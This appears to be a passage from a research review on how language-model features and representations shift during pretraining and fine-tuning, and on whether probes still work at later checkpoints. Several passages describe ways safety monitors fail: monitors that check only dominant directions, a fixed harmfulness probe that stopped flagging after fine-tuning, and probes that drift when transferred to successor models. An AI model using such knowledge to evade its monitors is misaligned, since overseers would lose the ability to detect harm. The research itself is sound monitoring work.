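A decoder norm shows how strongly a model represents a feature but not whether the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* addresses this by measuring each feature's effect on a task at different checkpoints. The task is subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to give a higher probability to the correct form of a verb than to a wrong one. The error on an input x is

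m(x) = log p(wrong) − log p(correct).

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the feature's activity is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, so m is −2.08. If removing a feature changes these to 0.6 and 0.3, m becomes −0.69 and the indirect effect is 1.39. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) of a feature at checkpoint c is its share of the total across the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

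RelIE꜀ = |IE꜀| / Σₖ |IEₖ|

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the task rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% within the first 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features that mattered most for the task kept changing.

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
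| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training progressed, the model relied less on features for particular words and word endings and more on features for broad grammatical categories. The checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens (about steps 500 and 2,000) fall on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. But the shift continued long after that point, even once accuracy had stopped improving.

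The trend has exceptions. Of the nine leading features specific to the final Pythia-1B checkpoint, two responded to line breaks and one had no clear meaning. The researchers labelled the features themselves, without looking at the RelIE values. They also checked the RelIE estimates by removing the most important features one by one. In Pythia-1B, the relative damage this caused at two checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.945 with RelIE, compared with 0.787 for a similar ratio of decoder norms. Decoder norms are therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to which features the model uses.

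Ge and colleagues saw a similar turnover in Pythia-160M. Throughout training, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance on subject–verb agreement, so the ability was localized to a small part of the dictionary. But different features mattered most at different times. In phrases like "The teachers near the desk", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. An ability can therefore remain concentrated in a few directions while those directions change.

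In multilingual models, features also shift from tokens to concepts, and from single languages to several. In BLOOM-1B, which *Crosscoding Through Time* also covers, some early features were specific to English or French. By the end of training, the languages shared more of their important features, especially the languages written in the Latin alphabet. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders on six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English model. At first, most features responded to apparently random text in both languages. At step 10,000, many responded to one word in one language, such as "known" in English or the word for "equipment" in Japanese. By the final checkpoint, more of them responded to a concept in both languages, such as defining a term.

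If one shared feature replaces separate English and Japanese ones, the concept becomes concentrated in fewer directions. But Inaba and colleagues didn't follow individual features, so they couldn't show that earlier features had merged. They also hand-sorted only the first 100 features at each checkpoint into tokens and concepts.

### Could the methods create the continuity they report?

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activity for all checkpoints, so it can't show one feature gradually changing what it responds to, as the feature for "firm" did in SAE-Track. It would have to represent such a change with several features or combine the old and new meanings in one. Ge and colleagues also initialized each feature with the same direction at every checkpoint, which may make later directions look more alike than they are. This shared starting direction would tend to hide a break, so it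 can't explain the sharp one at step 1,000.

The researchers argue that a crosscoder has little reason to combine unrelated features, since activating both at once would make the reconstructions worse. But they found that it sometimes splits one concept into several features over time. Three features in Pythia-160M responded to repeated text, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits, mostly among features that are active very often. A feature's measured lifetime therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and when a feature seems to vanish, another feature may still represent the same concept.

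The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look specific to one model when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The penalty can shrink a feature's decoder norm to near zero in one model even though the feature is present there, or the crosscoder can represent the same concept with different features in the two models. That paper used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's contribution. *Crosscoding Through Time* used the same kind, so some of its checkpoint-specific features may be artefacts. RelIE doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a feature whose decoder norm has shrunk to zero will also seem to have no effect. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features, which should reduce this shrinkage.

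SAE-Track could also create continuity because each autoencoder starts from the previous one and trains only briefly, so it may keep old features that it hasn't had time to replace. Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint, and features formed and aligned in much the same way. This makes it unlikely that early features dominated the results just by filling the dictionary first. But a backward chain also carries each dictionary over to the next checkpoint, so it can't rule out that old features persisted because training was too brief. That would make directions look more stable than they are, so it can't explain why they kept moving.

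The best evidence comes from results that hold across methods with different weaknesses. Stecher and colleagues used separate autoencoders, which have no built-in continuity, and also found rapid change before step 1,000 and directions that settled late. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) provides further evidence that directions change. When the researchers moved a dictionary between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia, it failed until they fitted a rotation. Pythia's features therefore probably rotate after they form, but estimates of how long individual features last are less reliable.

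Ge and colleagues also found the turning point in two other Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, in a small GPT-2 model, and when they used different text or half as many checkpoints. The finding applies mainly to middle layers. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from initialization. The largest model in which researchers have tracked features this way has 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the work used models of 1.8 billion or fewer.

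Few larger models have public checkpoints from early enough in training to look for the same turning point. In OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found that the readout changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training phase, but the peak wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance. The features in these studies mostly concern words, grammar and repeated text, and researchers have yet to use these methods to follow a concept such as harmfulness through pretraining.

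## Whether representations concentrate late in pretraining

Researchers use dictionaries to track individual features, but the results depend partly on how they built the dictionary. A simpler approach is to count how many directions a model's activations vary along at different points in training. If representations in general concentrated late, this count should fall towards the end.

### Counting directions with effective rank

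Effective rank is one such count. Researchers collect the activations for many inputs as the rows of a matrix and subtract the average row. The matrix's singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, measure how strongly the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ, and effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The exponent is the entropy of the shares pᵢ, which is highest when the shares are equal. Four equal singular values have shares of 1/4 each and an entropy of ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is 2.56.

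*When, Not How Much* (2026), which tests models of time series, defines effective rank this way. Other papers use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The squares of 7, 1, 1 and 1 are 49, 1, 1 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.33. *FinRegimeBench* (2026), a study of financial data, uses eigenvalues in one experiment and singular values in another. Effective ranks from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

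In the example, effective rank fell from 4 to 2.56 because one direction grew stronger while the other three did not change. A probe that reads a concept from one of those three would work as well as before. Effective rank describes the activations as a whole, so it can fall without any concept becoming more concentrated.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. OLMo-2 is an open model family from the research institute AI2, and these two models were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 15,000 web texts through the model, recorded the last layer's activation at the last token,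 and calculated the eigenvalue version of effective rank.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The initial collapse coincided with learning-rate warmup, which takes up the first 1% of training in Pythia. Effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what the researchers call the entropy-seeking phase, before declining in the compression-seeking phase. They found the same sequence in intermediate layers and with other texts. In OLMo-2-7B, the representations appeared to expand and compress again later in training.

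Each phase coincides with a change in behaviour. During the collapse, models repeat themselves. After 1,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B could repeat a single word, such as "dark", dozens of times.

During the expansion, Pythia models memorize short phrases. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared each model's predictions with those of a lookup system, which finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it there. In 72% of cases, this stretch was at most four tokens long. The models' agreement with the lookup system peaked towards the end of the expansion, then levelled off or dipped slightly.

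During the compression, the models got much better at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. The researchers think this is because the models were learning to use longer contexts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both the expansion and the compression. Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at about −0.6 to −0.9. But accuracy generally improves with training, so it will correlate with almost anything else that has a trend. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

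They also reproduced the three phases in a tiny linear model that sorts inputs into classes, which suggests a cause. Compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models, whose classes are the tokens in their vocabulary. The tiny model first learned to separate the common classes, then became more confident about them, which expanded its representation. When it began learning the rare classes, it had no spare dimensions and put much of the new information into the direction that was already strongest. Replacing the usual loss with squared error also eliminated the compression.

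If language models compress for the same reason, effective rank falls late in pretraining because more tokens have to share the same strong directions, which is nearly the opposite of each concept becoming localized in its own small part of the network.

### The strongest directions matter least

The directions that dominate the spectrum are also a poor guide to what the model has learned. Li and colleagues tested the models on SciQ after removing the strongest directions from the activations, then again after keeping only those directions.

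| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so the ten strongest directions are useless on their own for this task. Removing them also barely affects the models' performance. Even at the end of training, the models rely on information spread over many weaker directions. A monitor that checked only the few directions with the most variation could easily miss the concept it was meant to detect.

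Effective rank also doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will work. *When, Not How Much* compared six pretrained time-series models with randomized versions of themselves. The change in effective rank had a correlation of −0.44 with the change in probe performance across the five data sets combined, but no significant correlation within any single data set.

### Fine-tuning can reverse the compression

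Li and colleagues also measured effective rank during the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The developers first trained the model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization), and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

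The researchers link the rise to memorizing the training examples. They fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of conversations, and those from later in pretraining fit that set better but did worse on a different one. They link the fall to a narrower range of answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, Tülu did better on competition mathematics than before when given 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when given 256.

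Whether activations look concentrated in a finished chat model therefore depends on which kind of training came last. Even if pretraining always ended in compression, a developer couldn't assume that later training would preserve it.

### How much of an activation the model needs

Effective rank treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured use directly by removing parts of an activation and running the rest of the model on what remained. They studied three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one (two sizes of EuroBERT and the French model ModernCamemBERT). They compared eight checkpoints of each model, using the outputs of six MLP blocks.

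They began by splitting each activation h into components,

h ≈ b + Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the direction of component i, uᵢ is how much of it this activation contains, and b is a fixed offset. They tried four standard ways of finding the directions, including singular value decomposition. Each model had a budget of about half as many components as the activation has dimensions.

A mask then gives each component a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1:

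ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ uᵢ vᵢ

The researchers fitted the weights by gradient descent, on texts they hadn't used to find the components, to minimize

(damage to whatever the mask should preserve) + 0.001 × Σᵢ zᵢ.

The second term pushes the weights towards zero, so a component keeps a high weight only if dropping it would do enough damage. To test a mask, they ran the model on new texts, replaced h with ĥ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compared the predictions with the original ones.

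Masks fitted to preserve the activation kept a median of 73.0% of the component budget, while masks fitted to preserve the model's output kept only 6.6% and reduced the accuracy of its top prediction by 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also fitted "fixed-head" masks, which kept 83.4%. These masks preserve what the model's output layer can read from the activation when a linear map replaces the layers in between.

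The medians hide large differences between models.

| Model | Kept to preserve activations | Kept to preserve output | Change in share kept for output, first to last checkpoint | Change in the output-preserving mask's effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 84.2% | 46.6% | +32 points | ×2.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 75.2% | 22.9% | +25 points | ×2.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.9% | 10.1% | +28 points | ×2.0 |
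| OLMo-1B | 20.8% | 0.6% | +1 point | ×2.2 |
| EuroBERT-210M | 73.1% | 6.6% | −3 points | ×0.2 |
| EuroBERT-610M | 57.5% | 2.7% | 0 points | ×0.5 |
| ModernCamemBERT | 73.0% | 0.8% | +2 points | ×2.2 |

Preserving the output took the equivalent of about 6 of 1,025 components in OLMo-1B, but about 120 of 257 in Pythia-70M. Some of this difference may come from the method, which didn't adjust the penalty for the size of the budget.

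The changes over training are more relevant to late concentration. In all three Pythia models, the output-preserving masks grew by at least 25 percentage points, but they disturbed the predictions more at the end of training than at the start. Pythia's output came to depend on more components of a layer as training went on.

In Pythia, variation in the activations usually became concentrated in fewer components over training, while the output came to depend on more of them. Bernas and colleagues measured this concentration with an effective rank computed from each component's share of the total energy (its average squared size). The effective rank was lower at the last checkpoint than at the first in 36 of 42 combinations of model and layer.

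These 36 cases don't show that the concentration came late. Comparing two checkpoints can't reveal a rise and fall between them, and the earliest Pythia checkpoints were at step 1,000 or 10,000, so most of the initial collapse was already over by then. The researchers also didn't subtract the average activation before the decomposition, so a growing average would look like concentration even if the variation around it stayed just as spread out.

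The direction of change over training also differed between models. In the Pythia models, all three kinds of mask affected predictions more as training went on (correlations of 0.83 to 1.00), while in EuroBERT-210M their effect fell (−0.79 to −0.62). The training task alone can't explain this, because ModernCamemBERT, like EuroBERT, is trained to fill in hidden words but followed the same trend as Pythia. With only one training run per model, chance differences between runs are hard to rule out.

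### Why a few components can be enough

An output-preserving mask typically produces an activation that is almost as far from the original as the average activation would be. The model's predictions survive because the later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For a small error Δ = ĥ − h, the change in the predictions is approximately

½ Δᵀ G Δ,

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose G is 0.0001 for one direction and 1 for another, and each holds one component. Dropping a component of size 10 along the insensitive direction causes a squared error of 100 but changes the predictions by only 0.005. Dropping a component of size 0.5 along the sensitive direction causes a squared error of 0.25 and changes the predictions by 0.125. A mask that preserves the activation would keep the large component, while a mask that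 preserves the output would keep the small one.

Bernas and colleagues offer this as an intuition and didn't measure G. Their data suggest the contrast is usually less stark, since components with more energy also tended to affect the loss more.

A mask may also be small because the MLP block contributes little to the prediction. The block only adds to the residual stream, so a mask can then discard almost all of its output without much harm. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some middle and deep layers can be removed or reordered with little effect on performance. In about 13% of cases, the output-preserving mask gave no component a weight above 0.5, perhaps simply because the model could do without that block on these texts.

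### Why this doesn't localize a named concept

Even where a few components do produce the model's predictions, nobody has shown that any of them represents a particular concept. The researchers chose components for their combined effect on predictions, without labelling what each responds to, and a single component can mix several concepts. Other components might have preserved the output equally well. The researchers also fitted new components at every checkpoint without matching them to earlier ones, so a mask that stays small throughout training could select different directions at each checkpoint.

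The choice of texts also matters for safety monitoring. The masks preserve predictions on web pages and Wikipedia articles, where the concept "this request is harmful" will rarely affect the predicted word, so a mask could discard that concept and still score well. The large fixed-head masks suggest that information readable by a linear map is spread over far more components than are needed to produce the output, but the map in that experiment predicted words rather than concepts.

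### Do effects move to later layers?

Concentration could also mean that a concept settles in particular layers. Bernas and colleagues measured how each mask's effect on predictions was distributed over the six layers, and computed its centre on a scale from 0 (the earliest layer they sampled) to 1 (the last). The centre would be 0.3 if half of the effect came from the earliest layer and the other five shared the rest equally, and 0.7 if half came from the last layer instead.

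Between the first and last checkpoints, the centre moved later in six of the seven models for activation-preserving masks (by a median of 0.34) and in all seven for fixed-head masks (by a median of 0.25). For output-preserving masks, it moved later in four models and earlier in three.

One of the more consistent findings across these models is that the damage from errors shifts towards later layers during training. The masks leave out part of the activation at every layer, and late in training, the omissions in later layers account for more of the total damage. This could happen without any concept moving, either because later layers take on more of the computation or because early layers become more tolerant of errors.

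### Late concentration as a general rule

Whether representations concentrate or spread out during training may depend on where training starts, as it did in Zylberberg and DeWeese's simulations of visual cortex. Song and colleagues used a related count of directions to measure how much the tokens within one document differ from one another. Eight trained models from five families all had about 117 effective directions, although their activations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. When Song and colleagues replaced the weights inside the models' layers with random ones, most networks collapsed towards few directions if the weights were small and spread out over many if they were large. Training from such networks would have to raise the count in the first case and lower it in the second to reach the same value.

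*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found that when a model with random initial weights was trained on time series, its effective rank collapsed in nearly all layers. When the model had already been trained on language, effective rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

The timing also varies. In Pythia-1.4B, Song and colleagues found the most abrupt change very early in training, between steps 256 and 512. The largest fall in dimensionality may therefore come at the start of pretraining, followed by an expansion that later compression only partly reverses.

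Late localization is therefore not a general rule for language models. The best-supported claim is that effective rank rises in the middle of pretraining and later declines, at least in Pythia and OLMo-2. This decline can reverse with more training, and it can coincide with the output depending on more components. No result in language models yet matches the late cleanup in modular addition, where researchers knew which directions represented the answer and could watch the others disappear. For a concept such as harmfulness, the equivalent test would be to fit probes at many checkpoints and count how many directions they need.

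## Reading one pretraining checkpoint with a tool fitted on another

Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint takes labels and computing time, so researchers sometimes fit a tool once and run it on other checkpoints. They can run it on earlier checkpoints to find out when a finished model's concepts first appeared, or on later ones to follow a model that is still training. Both uses assume that the model represents a concept in the same place at each checkpoint.

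### A dictionary from the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, at step 143,000, and applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. To collect the activations, they gave the model 26,074 exam questions with their answer options and kept the activation at the last token of each. The questions came from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which cover subjects from physics to law.

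The autoencoder was unusually small, with 512 features for activations of 5,120 numbers, and it kept only the feature with the largest value for each question. The researchers chose these settings because they produced the features that a language model could describe most accurately. To label a feature, the language model read the ten questions that activated it most and proposed a description, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". It then used the description to guess which of ten other questions activated the feature. The researchers discarded any feature for which it made more than one mistake.

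Fewer than 3% of these concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, then rose by 55.9 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end it exceeded 99%. Concepts from physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those from history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

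Sawmya and colleagues conclude that knowledge emerges at particular points in training. But a feature could enter the list only if some questions activated it at the last checkpoint, so the curve was bound to end near 100%. It therefore measures how closely earlier checkpoints resemble the last one, which may or may not reflect the model's knowledge at the time. The results for single subjects are also coarse, since only three features counted as history, labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

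The dip is the best reason to doubt that the curve tracks knowledge. If it did, Pythia-12B would have lost almost a third of the listed concepts in 10,000 steps, then regained them and many more in the next 10,000. The researchers suggest that the model may have reorganized its features, or that training may have become temporarily less effective. If the features were reorganized, the model could have kept the concepts even though the dictionary didn't detect them. The checkpoint at step 30,000 could also have been odd in some way. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues found that their dictionary reconstructed the readout unusually badly at step 116,000.

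### What a silent feature can mean

When a feature doesn't activate, the model may not represent the concept. It may also represent the concept along a direction that has rotated between checkpoints, or the concept's strength may have changed relative to the rest of the activation.

When Sawmya and colleagues compared layers of the finished model, they found that features from the earliest layers were active in those layers, mostly inactive in the middle layers and partly active again near the output. Anything the last layer represents about a question has to come through the middle layers, so that information must still have been there while the features were mostly inactive.

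The paper computes the feature values as z = E h, so halving every activation halves every value, and the same feature still has the largest one. In many other autoencoders, a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so smaller activations can turn it off. Uneven changes do matter here, because a feature is active only when its value is the largest. Suppose a physics question gives a physics feature the value 3 and a law feature the value 1, while a law question gives them 1 and 3. Each feature is active for one question. Now suppose that at an earlier checkpoint, every activation contains a constant part that adds 4 to the physics feature. The values become 7 and 1 for the physics question, and 5 and 3 for the law question. The law feature is then active for neither question, even though the two questions' activations differ by as much as before.

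To find out whether a concept was absent, researchers could fit a new tool at the early checkpoint. For example, they could use the exam questions' subject labels to fit a new probe for physics questions at step 1,000, then test it on questions that weren't used to fit it. The probe would need a baseline, because physics questions contain words like "velocity", which even an untrained network can distinguish from other words. He and colleagues used three baselines, fitting the same kind of probe to the untrained model, to the words of the prompt alone, and to random numbers.

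If the new probe works, researchers can run the same texts through both checkpoints and fit a map between the two sets of activations. An affine map multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, so unlike a rotation, it can also stretch and shift the space. In ideal cases, these tests would give the following results.

| The concept at the other checkpoint | Old tool | New probe | Old tool after a rotation | Old tool after an affine map |
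|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rotated | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Unevenly rescaled or shifted | Can fail | Works | Can fail | Works |

Here "absent" means only that no linear tool can read the concept.

### Alignment across model sizes

Sawmya and colleagues rotated activations to compare models of different sizes. To apply the Pythia-12B dictionary to a smaller model, they used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brings the smaller model's activations for the exam questions as close as possible to Pythia-12B's, much as Degenhart and colleagues did with electrodes. Sawmya and colleagues describe no such step for the earlier checkpoints of Pythia-12B, although the alignment would have been simpler there because all the activations have the same width.

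Even after the rotation, models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated less than 5% of the concepts, while Pythia-410M activated about 95%. The researchers suggest that smaller models lack the capacity to store these concepts. But Pythia-160M can probably tell a physics question from a legal one, and a new probe would have shown whether it can.

The paper checks the rotation with two scores for how similar the models' activations are. Both depend only on the lengths of the activations and the angles between them, which a rotation doesn't change, so a random rotation would have scored just as well. The scores therefore can't show whether this rotation worked, only how well the best possible rotation could work. For the smallest model, the angle-based score was only 0.34, so no rotation could have matched its activations closely to Pythia-12B's.

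Rotation probably doesn't explain the whole curve over time either. Most of the features Ge and colleagues tracked in smaller Pythia models had almost no strength before the turning point near step 1,000. The share of active concepts may therefore be low in the first 1,000 steps partly because the model hadn't learned some of them yet. A change in how the model represented its concepts more plausibly explains the dip at step 30,000, when the model had been learning features for a long time.

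### Readouts from other checkpoints

He and colleagues had the same problem with the readout, which scores the possible next tokens. An autoencoder fitted to the final readout of Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints. The researchers fitted a separate autoencoder at each of 32 checkpoints, and these explained 73 to 82% of the variance.

That success is weak evidence that the final concepts already existed. The separate autoencoders used 925 to 1,150 of their 8,192 features (11 to 14%) for each token, but a token's row in the readout has only 768 numbers. With more active features than dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct almost anything. The separate autoencoders were about this dense at every checkpoint, so their density doesn't show that early readouts were less sparse than later ones. A crosscoder of the same size that covered all the checkpoints is more informative because it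 used only 1.9 to 3.5% of its features for each token, but it had separate directions for each checkpoint.

The researchers tested transfer directly by applying one checkpoint's readout to another's activations. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, the concept was already present, since a new probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects, but the model still chose verbs at chance. The best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint also performed at chance on the step-512 activations.

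In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final checkpoint's readout favoured the correct verb in 92.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for the step-1,000 readout. Rotating the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible lowered its accuracy to 56.6%. The rotation had to fit the rows for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens at once, and the best overall fit can distort the few directions that distinguish "is" from "are".

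A good overall fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular concept will transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) found the same for probes moved between Gemma, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 models. More flexible maps matched the paired activations better but didn't make the probes transfer better.

### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

Forward transfer matters more for monitoring, since a developer would want to keep using a probe as training continues. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that forward transfer can fail quickly. The models were apparently small eight-layer transformers trained on stories that a program generated from a template. Probes read facts such as a character's name or the place from the activations. After 1,500 more training steps, the old probes were close to chance in all three models tested.

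The information was still there. Dingeto ran about 7,000 inputs through both versions of the model and fitted an affine map, choosing A and b to minimize

Σ ‖A h_new + b − h_old‖².

The old probe could then read A h_new + b as if it were an old activation. This restored its original performance in all three cases, and in six others where the probe came from a model trained with a different random seed. Like some methods for realigning brain decoders, this one needs no labels, because each input gives a pair of activations, one old and one new. It may need more data in larger models. With activations of 4,096 numbers, each output of the map has 4,097 unknowns, and 7,000 pairs would barely be enough to determine them without extra constraints.

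A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, because it cannot change the angles between directions. Suppose the old model represented two facts along directions at right angles, with one probe for each, and training has left those directions only 30 degrees apart. The best rotation places them symmetrically between the probes, so each probe picks up its own fact with a weight of 0.87 and the other fact with a weight of 0.5. An affine map can restore the right angle. In Dingeto's tests, the map needed non-rotational changes along about 16 to 64 directions to recover nearly all of the performance, while changes along one or four directions recovered almost nothing.

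In one case in the same paper, the information itself faded. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued training without it. New probes, fitted at each stage, had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 at the start. This fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps and to about 0.8 after 2,000, close to the level in a model that never had the extra objective. Realigning an old probe couldn't have fixed this, because even new probes did worse.

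Stecher and colleagues tested old detectors over a much longer stretch of pretraining. They replaced the weights that detect the persistent features in the final model with those from step 1,000. This raised the prediction loss by 0.58 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.44 in Pythia-410M. Removing the features altogether raised it by 0.90 and 0.52, so the old detectors had lost most of their usefulness. As in the study's other swaps, much of the effect may come from features for things like broken characters.

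### Probes that kept working for most of pretraining

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, had much more success using probes on later checkpoints. Their probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, so developers can estimate its test scores without having it write out every answer. For OLMo-3-7B, this cut evaluation time per checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3. The researchers created the training labels by having the model answer each question eight times and recording how often it was right. The questions came from six benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and programming.

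The main probe is a small transformer that receives the model's activations from every layer. The table compares the earliest probe for each model with one fitted at or near the end of pretraining. A training step uses a different amount of text in each model.

| Model | Earliest probe | AUC at its own checkpoint | AUC at the last checkpoint | Late probe's AUC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
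| OLMo-3-7B | Step 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 (from step 1,400,000) |
| Apertus-8B | Step 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 (from step 2,627,000) |

Keeping the old probe lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.04. In the larger OLMo-3-32B, a probe from step 100,000 had an AUC of 0.747 at step 656,000, close to the 0.757 of a probe from step 600,000.

Liu and colleagues also tried a probe that uses LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a model's weights, but it did not last as long. In OLMo-3-7B, its AUC fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the last checkpoint. The researchers think the corrections stopped fitting as the weights changed.

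### Why some tools last longer

Timing probably explains part of the difference. The earliest probes for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B came from about 15% of the way through pretraining, while Pythia's features form and rotate fastest in roughly the first 1%. The 1,500 steps in Dingeto's experiment may also have been a large part of a toy model's training. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long a tool will keep working.

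The probes also differed. Dingeto's depended on particular directions in one layer. The main probe in Liu and colleagues' study, a small transformer, combines all the layers nonlinearly, so it could rely on several cues for the same thing, some of which may survive when others change. Linear probes had an average AUC of only 0.58 on this task at step 800,000, barely better than chance. The transformer probe's success therefore doesn't show that any single direction stayed in place.

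It may not even show that the probe was tracking the model. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a probe can get a good AUC by recognizing them. The transformer probe could do this because its input includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's words before the model processes them. A classifier given only the question's text would be a useful baseline, but the study instead compares the probes with a linear probe and a prediction from the model's loss.

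A test with deliberately damaged models gives some support to this explanation. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B at step 800,000, which lowered its average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still separated easier questions from harder ones, with its AUC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760. But it greatly underestimated the model's decline, since its prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop.

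The same happened without added noise in Apertus-8B, where the squared error of the earliest probe's predictions rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of pretraining while its AUC stayed near 0.75. Drifting scores can also make a safety monitor miss harmful text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment in which a fixed probe stopped flagging such text because its scores had fallen below the threshold, although the harmful and harmless activations were still separable.

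## Safety probes moved from a base model to its successors

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further to make the successors people use, such as chat models and reasoning models. One base model can have many successors, so a probe that worked on all of them would save a lot of labelling and refitting. Whether that is possible depends on how far the extra training moves a concept. It also depends on how the probe is judged, because a probe can still rank requests correctly when it no longer raises alarms at the right times.

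### One probe on eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

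Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while the same question about a person is unsafe. Each probe used the activations of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data. Tsatsos also computed a safety direction for every model, the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones, and measured how far it had rotated in each successor.

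| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe's AUC on the base model | Old probe's AUC on the successor | New probe's AUC on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
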